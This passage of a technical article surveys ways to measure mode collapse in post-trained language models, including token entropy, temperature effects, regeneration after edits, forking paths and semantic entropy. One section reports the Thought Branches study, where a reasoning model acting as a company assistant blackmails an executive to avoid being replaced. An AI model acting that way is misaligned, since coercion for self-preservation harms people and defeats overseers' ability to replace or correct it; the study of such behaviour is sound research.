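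A hundred stories sampled from this model would include about 95 different ones, yet by this average it is far more collapsed than the model with a single ending, which had 0.994 nats per token. Plotting entropy by position, as Yang and colleagues did for their models, would show the high entropy at the first word.

Yu and colleagues report something similar in real models. GTPO, one of the reinforcement-learning methods they tested, drove the average token entropy close to zero early in training. For each problem, they also computed an effective number of strategies, which is the exponential of the entropy over strategies in valid solutions. After GTPO, this number was 84% of its original value in a 3-billion-parameter model and 86% in a 7-billion-parameter model.

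These percentages are hard to interpret without the original numbers. If the untrained model used an effective 1.2 strategies per problem, keeping 84% would mean it had collapsed to about one. GTPO, which had very low token entropy, also had the lowest retention of all the methods at both sizes, so its entropy would be misleading only about how much variety remained.

### When one token is the whole outcome

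Token entropy equals outcome entropy when the answer is a single token and each outcome corresponds to one token. The within-outcome entropy is then zero, and because $N = 1$, the sequence entropy is also the same number. This is why the random-number prompts of 2022 and 2023 worked.

The match no longer holds if the model can give one number in several forms, such as digits or words, or if it reasons before it answers. The reasoning may settle the number, so the answer token has almost no entropy in any sample, even though different samples reach different numbers. An evaluator who averaged the entropy at the answer token would conclude that the model always gave the same answer. The evaluator can avoid this error by averaging the probabilities across samples before computing the entropy, or by counting how often each answer appears.

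### What a higher temperature restores

Raising the sampling temperature is a practical test because temperature acts on one token at a time, regardless of the plot. If a collapsed model were just a base model at a lower temperature, this would restore the lost endings as well as the lost wording.

Raising the temperature can add much more entropy to a story's wording than to its ending. Suppose one token decides the ending, with a probability of 99.9% for a wedding and 0.1% for the alternative, and each of the 500 other tokens is a choice between three words with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases the entropy of each word choice from 0.80 to 0.95 nats, which adds about 76 nats over the story. The probability of the alternative ending rises only to 1%, which adds about 0.05 nats. At a temperature of 2, that probability reaches 3%.

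Raising the temperature can even strengthen a collapse. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens at each step, and one of them, with a 1% chance, turns the story toward the wedding. A temperature of 1.5 raises that chance to about 4.5%, so the wedding tends to arrive sooner.

#### Janus's trials

In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, Janus raised text-davinci-002's sampling temperature to 1.4 and 1.9, and the samples still gave the stock answer. Janus also found no matching attractors in the base model, even at low temperatures. If post-training had only lowered the effective temperature, cooling the base model should have produced the same attractors.

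Janus considered a more selective repair, removing the near-certain tokens and rescaling the rest. But some tokens should be near-certain, such as the second half of a word, and removing those would produce gibberish. Deciding which to remove requires knowing what the text means.

The trials have limited bearing on the commenter's objection. Most tokens in the stock answers were nearly certain, so the wording had collapsed along with the content, and measuring token entropy would have detected the collapse. The trials show that raising the temperature doesn't undo a collapse of both wording and content, but they don't show what it does to a model whose stories still vary in wording.

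#### Form and content

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, concluded that temperature mostly changes the form of a text and not its meaning. They tested diversity measures on two kinds of response sets. A language model generated the first kind at different temperatures. People wrote the second kind, varying the wording in every set but the content in only some. In a set with similar content, five replies to "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" might all mean "not much" without repeating a phrase.

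Measures that count word sequences tracked temperature well but were poor at distinguishing varied content from similar content. Tevet and Berant inferred that temperature acts mainly on form. This inference is indirect, because the measures would also track temperature if it changed both form and content. Later studies measured content more directly at different temperatures, but their results conflict.

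#### Evidence that content stays narrow

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compares stories by narrative similarity. Given one story, a judge chose which of two others had the closer narrative. A model's self-similarity is how often the judge chose a second story by the same model over one from another source. For the temperature trials, the judge was a small trained model that had agreed with human annotators 77% of the time.

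The trials covered three versions of OLMo 3 7B from successive stages of post-training. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced self-similarity from 99.2% to 76.9% in the version with only supervised fine-tuning. Self-similarity barely changed in the version that had also gone through preference optimisation, or in the one that had gone through both preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. Varying top-p between 0.85 and 1 had no consistent effect on any of the three.

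The fine-tuned model's result is evidence that temperature can affect content, at least below 1. The lack of change in the other two models is harder to interpret because self-similarity is a relative measure. If raising the temperature made every model's stories more varied by the same amount, the judge could still choose the same-model story as often as before. The trials also stopped at 1.0, so they don't cover the higher temperatures that people use to force more variety.

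In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tested slightly higher temperatures, from 0.6 to 1.1, and measured the variety of content on an absolute scale. They asked models for stories beginning "Once upon a time", had a language model label each story on eight attributes, such as its location, genre and main character's name, and averaged the entropies of the labels. In models with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, raising the temperature lowered the judged quality of the stories and, beyond a certain point, stopped adding variety to their content.

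In the same study, Springer and colleagues also restored variety by training models to write a few tags, such as a topic or a location, before each story. They excluded the tags from the training objective during fine-tuning to preserve the wide range of tags the model had learned in its first phase of training. For a model with 2.5 billion parameters, the average label entropy was 8.56 before fine-tuning, 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.30 after fine-tuning with tags. It fell to 7.01 when the model trained with tags wrote stories without them.

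The ordinary and tagged models used the same sampling settings, so the sampler cannot explain the difference. A few tokens that determined the content early increased variety more than extra randomness throughout the story did. This is similar to the imaginary model whose first word determined the plot. However, the models were small and Springer and colleagues trained them from scratch, so the result may not hold for large assistants.

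Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found the widest gap between vocabulary and meaning, in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*. They let three copies of a model talk to each other for 200 rounds without a set topic, and measured diversity between separate runs by the distance between their embeddings. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 multiplied the vocabulary by about 36 for Microsoft's Phi-4 and by about 21 for a model they call GPT-4-mini. But diversity between runs fell from 0.45 to 0.02 for Phi-4 and from 0.27 to 0.04 for GPT-4-mini.

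These figures don't show that raising the temperature makes coherent conversations more alike. A 36-fold increase in vocabulary at a temperature of 2 suggests nonsense like that in Janus's samples, and an encoder may place one run of nonsense close to another. Kong and colleagues found that the effect of temperature was not monotonic, so results at the two extremes are a poor guide to the range in between. None of the five temperatures they tried, which included 0.5 and 1.2, produced a statistically significant gain in semantic diversity over their default of 0.9, but with only three runs per condition, they could have missed a modest gain.

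#### Evidence that content widens

Other experiments found that raising the temperature does increase the variety of content. According to *The Price of Format* (2025), higher temperatures reliably raised both semantic diversity and entropy, although the templates that mark the turns of a chat limited the gain. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), diversity increased with temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, measured on 15 samples per prompt. Having the model think in a mixture of languages at a temperature of 1.0 gave about as much diversity as thinking in English at 2.0.

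A smaller increase in temperature might also be enough for some tasks. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) had a model predict how stories would end, drawing 100 predictions at each position. At a temperature of 1.0, the predictions clustered around the likeliest narratives, while at 1.2 they covered a broad range of plausible endings and stayed coherent. The paper gives this as its reason for choosing 1.2, not as the result of an experiment on temperature.

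It may not be possible to raise the temperature far before the text breaks down. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) found that lexical diversity came reasonably close to that of human writing at a temperature of 1.0. Between 1.1 and 1.3, it far exceeded the human level and the text became nonsensical. Yet *Spoiler Alert* found its predictions coherent at 1.2, so the limit evidently depends on the model and the task. Short predictions also give the sampler fewer chances to draw a token that makes the text incoherent.

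In these experiments, raising the temperature often increased the variety of content as well as wording, especially from a low starting temperature. But it did not reliably restore the content that post-training removed, and an increase in semantic diversity at high temperatures could come from incoherent samples. An evaluator who uses temperature as a test should measure wording, content and coherence at each setting.

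### How likely a miss is

The worked examples prove that token entropy can stay high even when a model has lost every ending but one. They don't establish whether training produces such models, which depends on whether it limits stories to one ending without making the wording less varied.

One common form of training gives a reason to expect this. The KL penalty in RLHF discourages large departures from the starting model, but fixing an ending requires very little divergence. If the starting model gives an ending a probability $P(s)$, the smallest divergence that makes it certain is

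$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = -\ln P(s)$$

The model that achieves this minimum produces only stories with that ending and keeps their relative probabilities from the starting model. If the ending is one of twenty equally likely ones, the divergence is 3.0 nats over the whole story. Narrowing the wording produces a much larger divergence. If the words available at each step are equally likely, removing half of them at each of 500 steps gives a divergence of $500 \ln 2$, or 347 nats. A reward that depended only on the ending, combined with a KL penalty, would therefore favour a model with a fixed ending and unrestricted wording.

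Training is rarely this selective in practice. Reward models respond to tone and format as well as content, and supervised fine-tuning copies the style of its examples along with their subject matter. The measured falls in token entropy are also far too large to come from lost endings alone. In Yang and colleagues' measurements, post-training typically cut branching factors by a factor of 2 to 5. Even halving the branching factor lowers entropy by $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats per token, which adds up to about 347 nats over a 500-token story. Losing nineteen endings out of twenty could explain only 3 of those nats. Nearly all of the fall must come from less variety in the wording and finer details of the story.

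Cheng and colleagues found that token entropy and variety of content also tend to rise and fall together. In a regression across tasks, prompts and models, higher token entropy was associated with larger distances between the embeddings of a model's outputs, with a coefficient of 0.688. Post-training nearly tripled the strength of this relationship. They interpret this to mean that post-trained models convert uncertainty about tokens into variety of meaning more effectively. The relationship could also have strengthened because post-training removed mostly superficial choices of wording, so that more of the remaining choices affected the content.

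The association may partly reflect the prompts, since a request for a story allows more variety in both wording and content than a maths problem does. It still suggests that a model with little variety of content will often have low token entropy too. But the low entropy would come almost entirely from the narrower wording, and it would be nearly the same if the model still produced every ending.

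## Measuring over longer stretches of text

The commenter in the 2023 debate suggested measuring entropy over longer sequences instead of single tokens. Adding up the token entropies over the whole output is the most literal way to do this, but the total counts every difference in wording, so it can rise even if all the endings become the same. To learn about the endings, an evaluator has to examine how the later parts of a text depend on the earlier ones, for example by editing a story in the middle and letting the model continue it.

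### Canopy Entropy

Cheng and colleagues call the total Canopy Entropy, because they picture a model's possible outputs as a tree and the finished outputs as its canopy. It is the sequence entropy, averaged over prompts, with the end of the text counted as a token. It has two parts, one for an output's length $N$ and one for its content:

$$\mathrm{CE}^* = H(N \mid X) + H(Y_{1:N} \mid N, X)$$

Here $H(N \mid X)$ is the uncertainty about the length, and $H(Y_{1:N} \mid N, X)$ is the uncertainty about the content once the length is known.

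Averaging the summed token entropies over all sampled outputs and prompts gives an estimate of the total entropy. The estimate is too low when outputs are cut off at the maximum length, because it omits the entropy of the remaining tokens, but this matters little if few outputs are cut off. With $P$ prompts and $M$ outputs per prompt, the sampling error from differences between prompts shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{P}$, and the error from differences between outputs for the same prompt shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{PM}$. Extra outputs per prompt reduce only the second error, so an evaluator who can sample a fixed number of outputs may gain more from adding prompts.

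Cheng and colleagues computed the total on the same samples they used for their branching factors, with step-by-step thinking mode turned off in the post-trained Qwen model. The table gives Canopy Entropy in nats before and after post-training.

| Task | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 55.7 → 40.5 | 458 → 108 | 487 → 56.7 |
| Coding | 207 → 81.2 | 326 → 126 | 492 → 16.2 |
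| Sentence completion | 826 → 112 | 969 → 188 | 1,084 → 513 |
| Stories | 445 → 454 | 1,320 → 471 | 692 → 892 |

The total fell in every comparison except two, both on stories. Qwen's total rose by 2%, which is less than its standard error, but Gemma's rose by 29%, even though its branching factor on the same stories fell by 75%, from 8.68 to 2.16.

Gemma's total rose because its stories became longer. Its entropy per token fell by 62%, but its average story grew 3.4 times as long, from about 330 tokens to about 1,120. These lengths come from dividing each total by the entropy per token, pooled over all tokens. By the same calculation, Llama's stories became shorter, from about 660 tokens to 440, and its total fell by 64%.

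Uncertainty about when to stop, $H(N \mid X)$, adds little to these totals. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, it can't be more than about $\ln 4000$, or 8.3 nats. Nearly all of Gemma's extra 200 nats must therefore come from the content of the longer stories.

That content includes every choice of wording, so the increase doesn't show that the stories end in more ways. If Gemma had twenty equally likely endings and lost nineteen of them, the total would fall by 3.0 nats. Four extra tokens, at 0.80 nats each, would offset that drop. The standard errors of Gemma's two totals are 23 and 39 nats, so this experiment couldn't have detected a change that small.

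### Output length as a confounder

Post-training often changes how long outputs are, and length affects most measures of diversity, raising some and lowering others. A longer output has more total entropy, but it also reuses more words, so the share of its words that are distinct tends to fall. An evaluator could therefore conclude that the same set of longer stories is more varied or less varied, depending on the measure.

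Averaging entropy per token removes the direct effect of length, but entropy also changes with position, so the average for a longer output gives more weight to late positions. Comparing only the first 300 tokens of every output would avoid this but cut off the endings of longer stories. Asking both models for the same length is better when it works, but base models often don't follow length instructions.

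Cheng and colleagues study the interaction directly with what they call the length–entropy correlation. For each prompt, they correlate the outputs' lengths with their entropy per token, then average the correlations over prompts. A negative value means that a model's longer outputs tend to be more predictable per token than its shorter ones.

The correlation was negative for the base models in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and task. Post-training raised it in eleven of the twelve, most for Qwen on coding, from −0.41 to 0.61. It rose less on stories, from −0.27 to 0.16 for Qwen, from −0.24 to −0.13 for Llama, and from −0.17 to −0.015 for Gemma. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the longer outputs of post-trained models remain informative, whereas those of base models become redundant.

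"Informative" here means only that the next token is hard to predict. A model could have a positive correlation and still end every story with a wedding, if its longer stories had more varied wording. The correlation also compares different outputs, so it can't show whether entropy rises or falls as a single output gets longer. For example, a model might write some stories as short summaries and others as long dialogues, and the two kinds might differ in entropy from the first line onward. Early choices can affect length, and *Beyond the Opening* (2026) describes a persistent influence of the first token on how long a model reasons.

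### Editing a text and regenerating the rest

Janus's attractors suggest a more direct test of whether an ending is fixed. The evaluator changes a sentence partway through an output, deletes everything after it, and has the model continue. If the model returns to the old ending even though the new sentence points toward a different one, the ending doesn't depend much on the events before it.

In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, Janus did this with text-davinci-002's answer to a variation of "Are bugs real?" The original answer, generated at temperature 0, concluded that it was up to the individual to decide. Janus first changed "since there" to "since bugs" in the opening sentence. The model completed the altered sentence sensibly and ended with almost the same conclusion. Janus then rewrote the second sentence so that some people believed in bugs because they naively took "mere shadows to be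 substance". The final sentence came out word for word as before.

Janus kept editing the text until one answer escaped the template and stated that bugs were probably real. Usually, the text departed from the template only long enough to accommodate the edit, then returned to it. The model remained very confident throughout, even in the answer that escaped, so token entropy would have been low here too.

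These demonstrations use only one question, and Janus doesn't report how many edits failed to change the ending. Each edit also yields only one continuation at temperature 0, which can't show how often the model would reach other endings when sampled normally. The question also remained in the prompt, which could lead any continuation back to whether bugs are real.

For stories, an evaluator could make ten edits to each story and sample 50 continuations per edit at the usual temperature, which means generating 500 partial stories for every original. The evaluator should make the same edits for the base model and record how often each ending appears with and without them. Suppose an edit has the groom emigrate alone. If the post-trained model's share of stories ending in a wedding falls only from 95% to 90%, while the base model's falls from 20% to 2%, the post-trained model is returning to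 the wedding despite the plot. An edit provides little evidence if it is compatible with the old ending or comes too late for the model to change course.

#### Edits the model would not have written

A model may also return to its old ending because the edit was out of place. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied this in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they act. In the test scenario, a model working as a company's assistant learns that an executive is about to replace it and is having an affair. In some outputs, the model blackmails the executive. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might prevent the blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, into the model's reasoning.

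Inserting handwritten sentences into the model's reasoning had little effect on how often it chose blackmail. Sentences from other models, or from the same model in a different context, also had little effect. Macar and colleagues also had the model write many candidates for the next sentence, given its reasoning so far, and picked the ones with the intended meaning. These resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail altogether. The text immediately after the insertion showed no visible change for 24.5% of the handwritten sentences, compared with 11.4% of the resampled ones.

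An evaluator who tests stories with handwritten edits may therefore overestimate how strongly an ending attracts the model. Choosing edits from the model's own samples avoids this, but it takes more work, and a badly collapsed model may never write a sentence that leads away from the usual ending. The evaluator then has to get edits from elsewhere, and the base model's response to the same edits becomes more important as a control.

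Macar and colleagues also measured how persistently a sentence's content returns after the sentence is replaced. They substituted a sentence with a different meaning, let the model continue, and intervened again wherever similar content reappeared. A sentence's "resilience" is the number of interventions needed before its content stopped reappearing. Statements about self-preservation took only about one to four interventions, while statements of a plan were harder to remove.

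The same count could measure the strength of a wedding attractor. A high count would indicate that many different continuations lead back to a wedding. The test for whether a replacement is different would need changing, however. Macar and colleagues treat a replacement as different if its embedding similarity to the original is below the median. If that median came from a collapsed model's own replacements, about half of them would count as different however alike they were. A fixed threshold, or a check of whether the text mentions a wedding, would be safer.

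### Resampling from successive positions

An evaluator can also leave the text unedited and ask when its ending became certain. This involves cutting a finished story at several positions, sampling many continuations from each cut, and recording how they end. Let $o_t(s)$ be the share of continuations from position $t$ that reach ending $s$. The outcome entropy at that position is

$$H_t = -\sum_s o_t(s) \ln o_t(s)$$

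Plotting $H_t$ against $t$ shows how much uncertainty about the ending remains at each point in the text. With twenty equally likely endings, the curve starts at 3.0 nats. If a scene halfway through leaves only two equally likely endings, the curve drops to 0.69 nats there. It reaches zero when the ending is certain. For a model that always writes the same ending, the curve is zero from the start.

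This curve supplies what the split into outcome entropy and within-outcome entropy left out, namely which tokens determine the outcome. For a fixed prompt, the outcome entropy is the sum of the average drops at each token:

$$H(S) = \sum_t \big[ H(S \mid Y_{<t}) - H(S \mid Y_{\le t}) \big]$$

The average drop at a token can't exceed that token's entropy, but it can be far smaller. In the 500-token story with twenty endings, the drops add up to 3.0 nats, while the token entropies add up to 500 nats. The average curve never rises, but the curve for an individual story can, for example when a plot twist makes the ending uncertain again.

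The sign of collapse is a low value before the model has written anything, where the base model's value is high. A steep drop after the first sentence isn't a sign of collapse if different first sentences lead to different endings. Values at later positions show whether the model can still be diverted to a different ending.

#### Forking paths

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this kind of analysis at every token. They began with one output from GPT-3.5 for each prompt. At each position, they took up to ten alternatives to the token, each with a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answer from each continuation, and they weighted the answers by the probabilities of the tokens that led to them.

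On one question about an actress, the correct answer remained the most likely until the 34th token, where the model named the wrong actress. Nearly all continuations from that point gave her as the answer. The model's estimated confidence would be about 40% at the first token and close to 100% at the last, so measuring only at the last token would have missed the earlier uncertainty.

Bigelow and colleagues used a statistical test for abrupt changes in the distribution of outcomes. They found at least one such change in 63% of the examples of a letter-puzzle task, but in only 7% of the stories, or about 2 out of 30. The prompt required each story to finish with one of two supplied sentences, only one of which made sense as an ending, so a good model should usually have chosen that one. The low rate for stories is therefore poor evidence that their endings were fixed from the start.

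They also estimated how likely an output was to avoid every alternative token that would substantially change its outcome. With two possible endings, a substantial change is one that shifts their probabilities by at least about 42 percentage points. For stories, the average likelihood was 27%, even though abrupt changes along the original path were rare. Looking for changes along only one path can therefore miss forks that other samples would take. The 5% cutoff also excludes rare turns, such as a token with a 1% chance of starting a wedding, unless they occur in the continuations.

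The main obstacle is cost. Analyzing each original output took about a million tokens, or roughly $2 with GPT-3.5, and Bigelow and colleagues limited themselves to 30 examples for each of seven tasks. An evaluator who only needs the shape of the curve can use far fewer positions. Sampling 50 continuations at every 50th token of a 500-token story, starting from the end of the prompt, takes about 137,500 tokens. The evaluator can reuse the continuations sampled from the prompt alone for every story with that prompt. Fifty continuations will still miss rare endings, so a curve at zero doesn't prove that no other endings are possible.

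#### Gradual changes and transplanted text

The ending can become certain gradually rather than at a single token. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a reasoning model a misleading hint about a multiple-choice question. They then copied increasingly long parts of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 answers each time. Across 40 questions, the share of answers that followed the hint usually grew gradually. A test for abrupt changes could miss a story that drifts gradually towards a wedding.

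Copying text between prompts can also help separate the effect of the story so far from the effect of the model. An evaluator could give the first half of a post-trained model's story to the base model and sample several endings from both models. If the base model's endings vary while the post-trained model's don't, the first half left the ending open, and the lack of variety comes from the post-trained model. If neither model's endings vary, the first half probably determined the ending. The base model might continue the text as something other than a story, so the evaluator should check that its continuations are still stories.

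#### Echoes of a plot

Instead of a list of possible endings, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, used the story's own events. They divided a story into segments, cut it after each one, and sampled continuations from every cut. GPT-4 then judged whether each continuation contained a development similar to a later segment of the original. If $p_{i,j}$ is the share of continuations from segment $j$ that repeat segment $i$, the score for segment $i$ is

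$$SG_i = -\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \lambda^j \ln p_{i,j}}{\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \lambda^j}$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant below 1, so that the earliest cuts get the most weight. An event that half of the continuations repeat from every cut has a score of 0.69, and one that only 1% repeat has a score of 4.6. A low score for a story's ending would mean that the model was already heading there near the beginning.

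In one example, GPT-4 wrote 100 continuations of a very short story by Franz Kafka, starting after the narrator asks a policeman the way to the station. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up and turns away, but none of the continuations resembled this. In 50 of them the policeman told the narrator to take the second left, in 18 he told him to take the second right, and 16 mentioned a bakery as a landmark.

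Xu and colleagues applied the score to 100 stories containing about 3,700 segments. GPT-4 and Llama-3 often repeated combinations of plot elements from their own stories, and even from each other's, but rarely from stories by people. This is good evidence that the models are repetitive, but it doesn't measure how varied human writers are, because the continuations always came from a model. The human stories' high scores show that models rarely wrote what those people wrote. A hundred people continuing the Kafka story might also have often sent the narrator to the left.

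The full score requires many judgements because every segment must be compared with continuations from every earlier cut. A story of 37 segments, about the average here, has 666 such pairs, so ten continuations per cut would require 6,660 judgements. Scoring only the final segment would require 360. Several example segments score 13.82, which is $-\ln 10^{-6}$, so the calculation apparently replaces a share of zero with one in a million. Such high scores should be read with care because no realistic number of continuations could establish that an event is so rare.

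### Finding passages that recur

The least demanding of these methods requires only a set of finished outputs. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) sampled 100 outputs for each of 80 prompts from Llama-2 models before and after RLHF. They aligned the outputs with MAFFT, a program that biologists use to align DNA and protein sequences. MAFFT allows for insertions and deletions, so it can match a passage that appears later in one output than in another.

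Li and colleagues then looked for "anchor spans", passages of at least 30 characters that appeared at the same aligned position in at least 20% of the outputs. The RLHF models' answers often shared several anchor spans in the same order, with different text in between. The base models' answers had no such shared structure. The RLHF models' outputs overlapped most at the beginning and the end, so answers that diverged in the middle tended to become similar again.

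This happened even though the two sets of outputs had similar lexical diversity. Li and colleagues used a top-p of 0.7 for the base models and 0.9 for the RLHF models, which made the variety of short token sequences similar. For the 70-billion-parameter pair, about 49% of four-token sequences were distinct in the base model's outputs and 44% in the RLHF model's. Yet the most common ten-token sequence for a prompt appeared in 60% of the RLHF outputs on average. A measure of overall lexical variety can therefore miss repetition concentrated in a few passages.

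Token entropy might also have detected this repetition. The RLHF models gave their most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9 on their own outputs, while the base models' average was well below 0.7. The base model remained less confident even after Li and colleagues matched the diversity of the outputs. They suggest that the recurring passages act as an outline, which helps a model write a long text by making its own future more predictable. The alignments are consistent with this, but they would look much the same if the model had only learned stock phrases for introductions and conclusions.

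Many of the prompts also called for similar answers, such as a request for the main differences between Python and JavaScript. An evaluator testing for collapse should use prompts that allow variety, ignore greetings and stock closings, and look for spans that recur after post-training but not before. The method doesn't require token probabilities, so it works on hosted models.

The alignment's main weakness is that it matches wording, so it can miss repeated events. Half of GPT-4's continuations of the Kafka story sent the narrator to the second left, but "the second left" is only 15 characters long. With a 30-character minimum, the alignment would miss this repetition unless the surrounding words matched too.

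## Sorting samples by what happens in them

Aligning outputs by their wording misses events that recur in different words. To find such repetition, an evaluator can sort the outputs into classes by what happens in them and compute the entropy of the distribution over classes. The main difficulties are deciding which stories count as the same and drawing enough of them, because a small sample makes the entropy estimate too low.

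### From counts to entropy

The evaluator draws $k$ outputs independently for one prompt and assigns each to exactly one class. If class $i$ receives $n_i$ outputs, the estimated outcome entropy is

$$\hat H = -\sum_i \frac{n_i}{k} \ln \frac{n_i}{k}$$

Suppose that 17 of 20 stories end in a wedding, two in a journey and one in a death. The shares are 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, which gives an entropy of 0.52 nats, or 1.7 effective endings. Twenty stories can have at most twenty different endings, so the highest possible entropy is $\ln 20$, or 3.0 nats.

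The evaluator should compute the entropy for each prompt separately and then average the results. If a model ends every story with a wedding for one prompt and with a death for another, pooling the two equal-sized sets gives an entropy of 0.69 nats, even though the endings don't vary within either prompt.

Twenty stories also leave a lot of uncertainty. With 17 weddings among them, a 95% confidence interval for the model's true share of weddings runs from about 64% to 95%. An ending that never appears in 20 stories could still have a probability of up to 14%.

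Some researchers (e.g. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026, *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*) divide the entropy by its maximum, $\ln k$, where $k$ is the number of samples, to make results comparable across sample sizes. This works poorly for a model with a small, fixed set of endings. If two endings are equally likely, the entropy is about 0.69 nats however many stories the evaluator draws, but the normalised value is about 0.30 with 10 stories and 0.15 with 100. It's safer to report the unnormalised entropy along with the sample size.

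### Grouping answers by mutual entailment

The best-known way to form classes comes from research on unreliable answers. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) wanted to measure a model's uncertainty about what to answer, but not about how to phrase it. They sample several answers to a question, group those that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy over the groups, which they call semantic entropy.

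A second model groups answers that have the same meaning. It puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that neither can be true without the other. As answers to the same question, "Paris" and "It's Paris" entail each other, but "Paris" and "Rome" do not.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used the method to find confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from sample to sample. They drew ten answers per question. Averaged over 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy was higher for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a right one 79% of the time. For an entropy computed over exact wordings, which treats every paraphrase as a different answer, the figure was 69%. This is good evidence that grouping by meaning removes variation unrelated to content.

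A low value is a good sign in that setting because it means the model answers consistently, but for a story prompt it could indicate collapse.

#### Why it suits answers better than stories

Mutual entailment is a very strict test for long texts. Two stories belong to the same class only if every statement in each follows from the other, so a different name for the bride puts them in separate classes. Twenty wedding stories would probably form twenty classes, with an entropy of 3.0 nats, the same as twenty stories with nothing in common.

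The test can be too strict even for a single sentence. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a British broadcaster launched its digital service. Some answers gave only the year and others the full date, so the method put them in different groups and wrongly treated the model as uncertain. They acknowledge that equivalence is harder to apply to passages with many statements, which may agree only in part. For biographies, they split the text into individual claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of new answers to each question.

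Stories need a similar step. The evaluator can ask a model to state each story's ending in one short sentence and then group the sentences. Pishehvar and colleagues do something like this with maths problems, grouping short extracted answers instead of whole outputs. The evaluator has to specify how detailed the sentences should be, because "They marry on a beach" and "They marry in a church" don't entail each other, whereas "The couple marries" covers both.

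#### Counts or probabilities

The original semantic entropy weights each answer by the probability the model assigns it. The discrete version only counts answers, so it also works on hosted models that don't return probabilities. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the two versions gave nearly identical class shares on average for short answers.

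That agreement would not hold for stories. If the average log-probabilities of two 500-token stories differ by 0.02 nats per token, their totals differ by 10 nats, and the more likely story would get about 22,000 times the weight. A single story would dominate the estimate, so an evaluator of long outputs should use counts instead of probability weights.

#### How often the grouping is wrong

McCabe and colleagues also compared the entailment method with a human annotator. They had GPT-4-turbo generate questions with several correct answers, such as a request to name a piece by Beethoven, and kept 131 after a manual check. They sampled 100 answers to each question from GPT-4o-mini, and the annotator grouped the answers by meaning. On questions where the annotator found more than one meaning, two versions of the method agreed with the annotator on 84% and 85% of pairs of answers. On questions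 where the annotator judged all the answers equivalent, agreement was 80% and 89%. The two versions therefore separated 20% and 11% of pairs that the annotator considered the same, even though most answers were only a few words long.

### Labelling stories on fixed attributes

Instead of comparing stories with each other, a model can label each one separately. Labelling takes one pass over the stories, whereas comparing every pair of 20 stories in both directions takes 380 judgements. Springer and colleagues used this approach in their study of training with tags. Their labeller, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, read stories of up to 512 tokens and described each one in exactly one word for each of eight categories:

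- a summary of the story
- the main character's name
- the location
- the genre
- the narrative structure
- the cultural or mythic context
- the flavour of the worldbuilding
- the dominant imagery

Springer and colleagues used the average entropy of these labels to compare released models in the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the Llama 3 family, from 1 to 70 billion. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones. After post-training, larger models wrote less varied stories than smaller ones, so the largest models had lost the most variety. They credit Zhang and colleagues' NoveltyBench with first reporting this reversal.

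They then tried prompts meant to restore variety. One had the model write down ideas before the story, and another asked for 2, 8 or 32 different stories in a single context. Asking for several stories raised the entropy, but neither approach closed the gap to the base models. The evidence for the effect of size is weaker in the three small models that Springer and colleagues trained themselves. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the label entropy by 1.38 at 0.6 billion parameters, 1.83 at 1 billion and 1.68 at 2.5 billion, so the drop didn't grow steadily with size.

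A separate experiment shows that the labels respond to a known change in content. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the 2.5-billion-parameter model on sets of about 200,000 short stories spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics, then used the labeller to identify the topics of the stories the model wrote. With ordinary fine-tuning, the entropy of those topics followed the topic entropy of the training set. The result also suggests that fine-tuning on a narrow range of stories is one cause of collapse.

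#### What the average leaves out

None of the eight categories covers how a story ends, so a model could end every story with the hero getting married and still score well on names, places and imagery. Narrative structure comes closest, but one word such as "quest" gives little information about how the quest turns out. An evaluator interested in endings should add a category for them and report it separately.

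An average over categories also can't show whether they vary together. Suppose a model uses four names and four locations equally often. There are sixteen combinations if any name can occur with any location, but only four if each name always occurs with its own location. The average entropy is $\ln 4$ in both cases. Treating each combination of labels as a class would show the difference, but it requires far more stories.

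The instruction to be specific also produces a very large number of labels. Springer and colleagues give the entropy of their training sets in bits, so their label entropies are probably in bits too. If so, the drop from 8.56 to 6.88 in the largest of their own models means that the effective number of labels per category fell from about 377 to about 118. Some of those labels are probably near-synonyms, such as "forest" and "woods", which count as different locations.

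A fixed list of labels avoids synonyms. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, which compared stories that people wrote with different amounts of AI help, GPT-4o assigned each story to one or more of nine genres. Stories written without AI averaged 3.45 genres each, and stories from the group that left the most creative work to the AI averaged 4.07. A higher average doesn't mean that the stories differ more from each other, since they could all have the same four genres. When a story can have several labels, the evaluator has to treat each combination as a class or compute a separate entropy for the presence of each label.

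### Trained judges of equivalence

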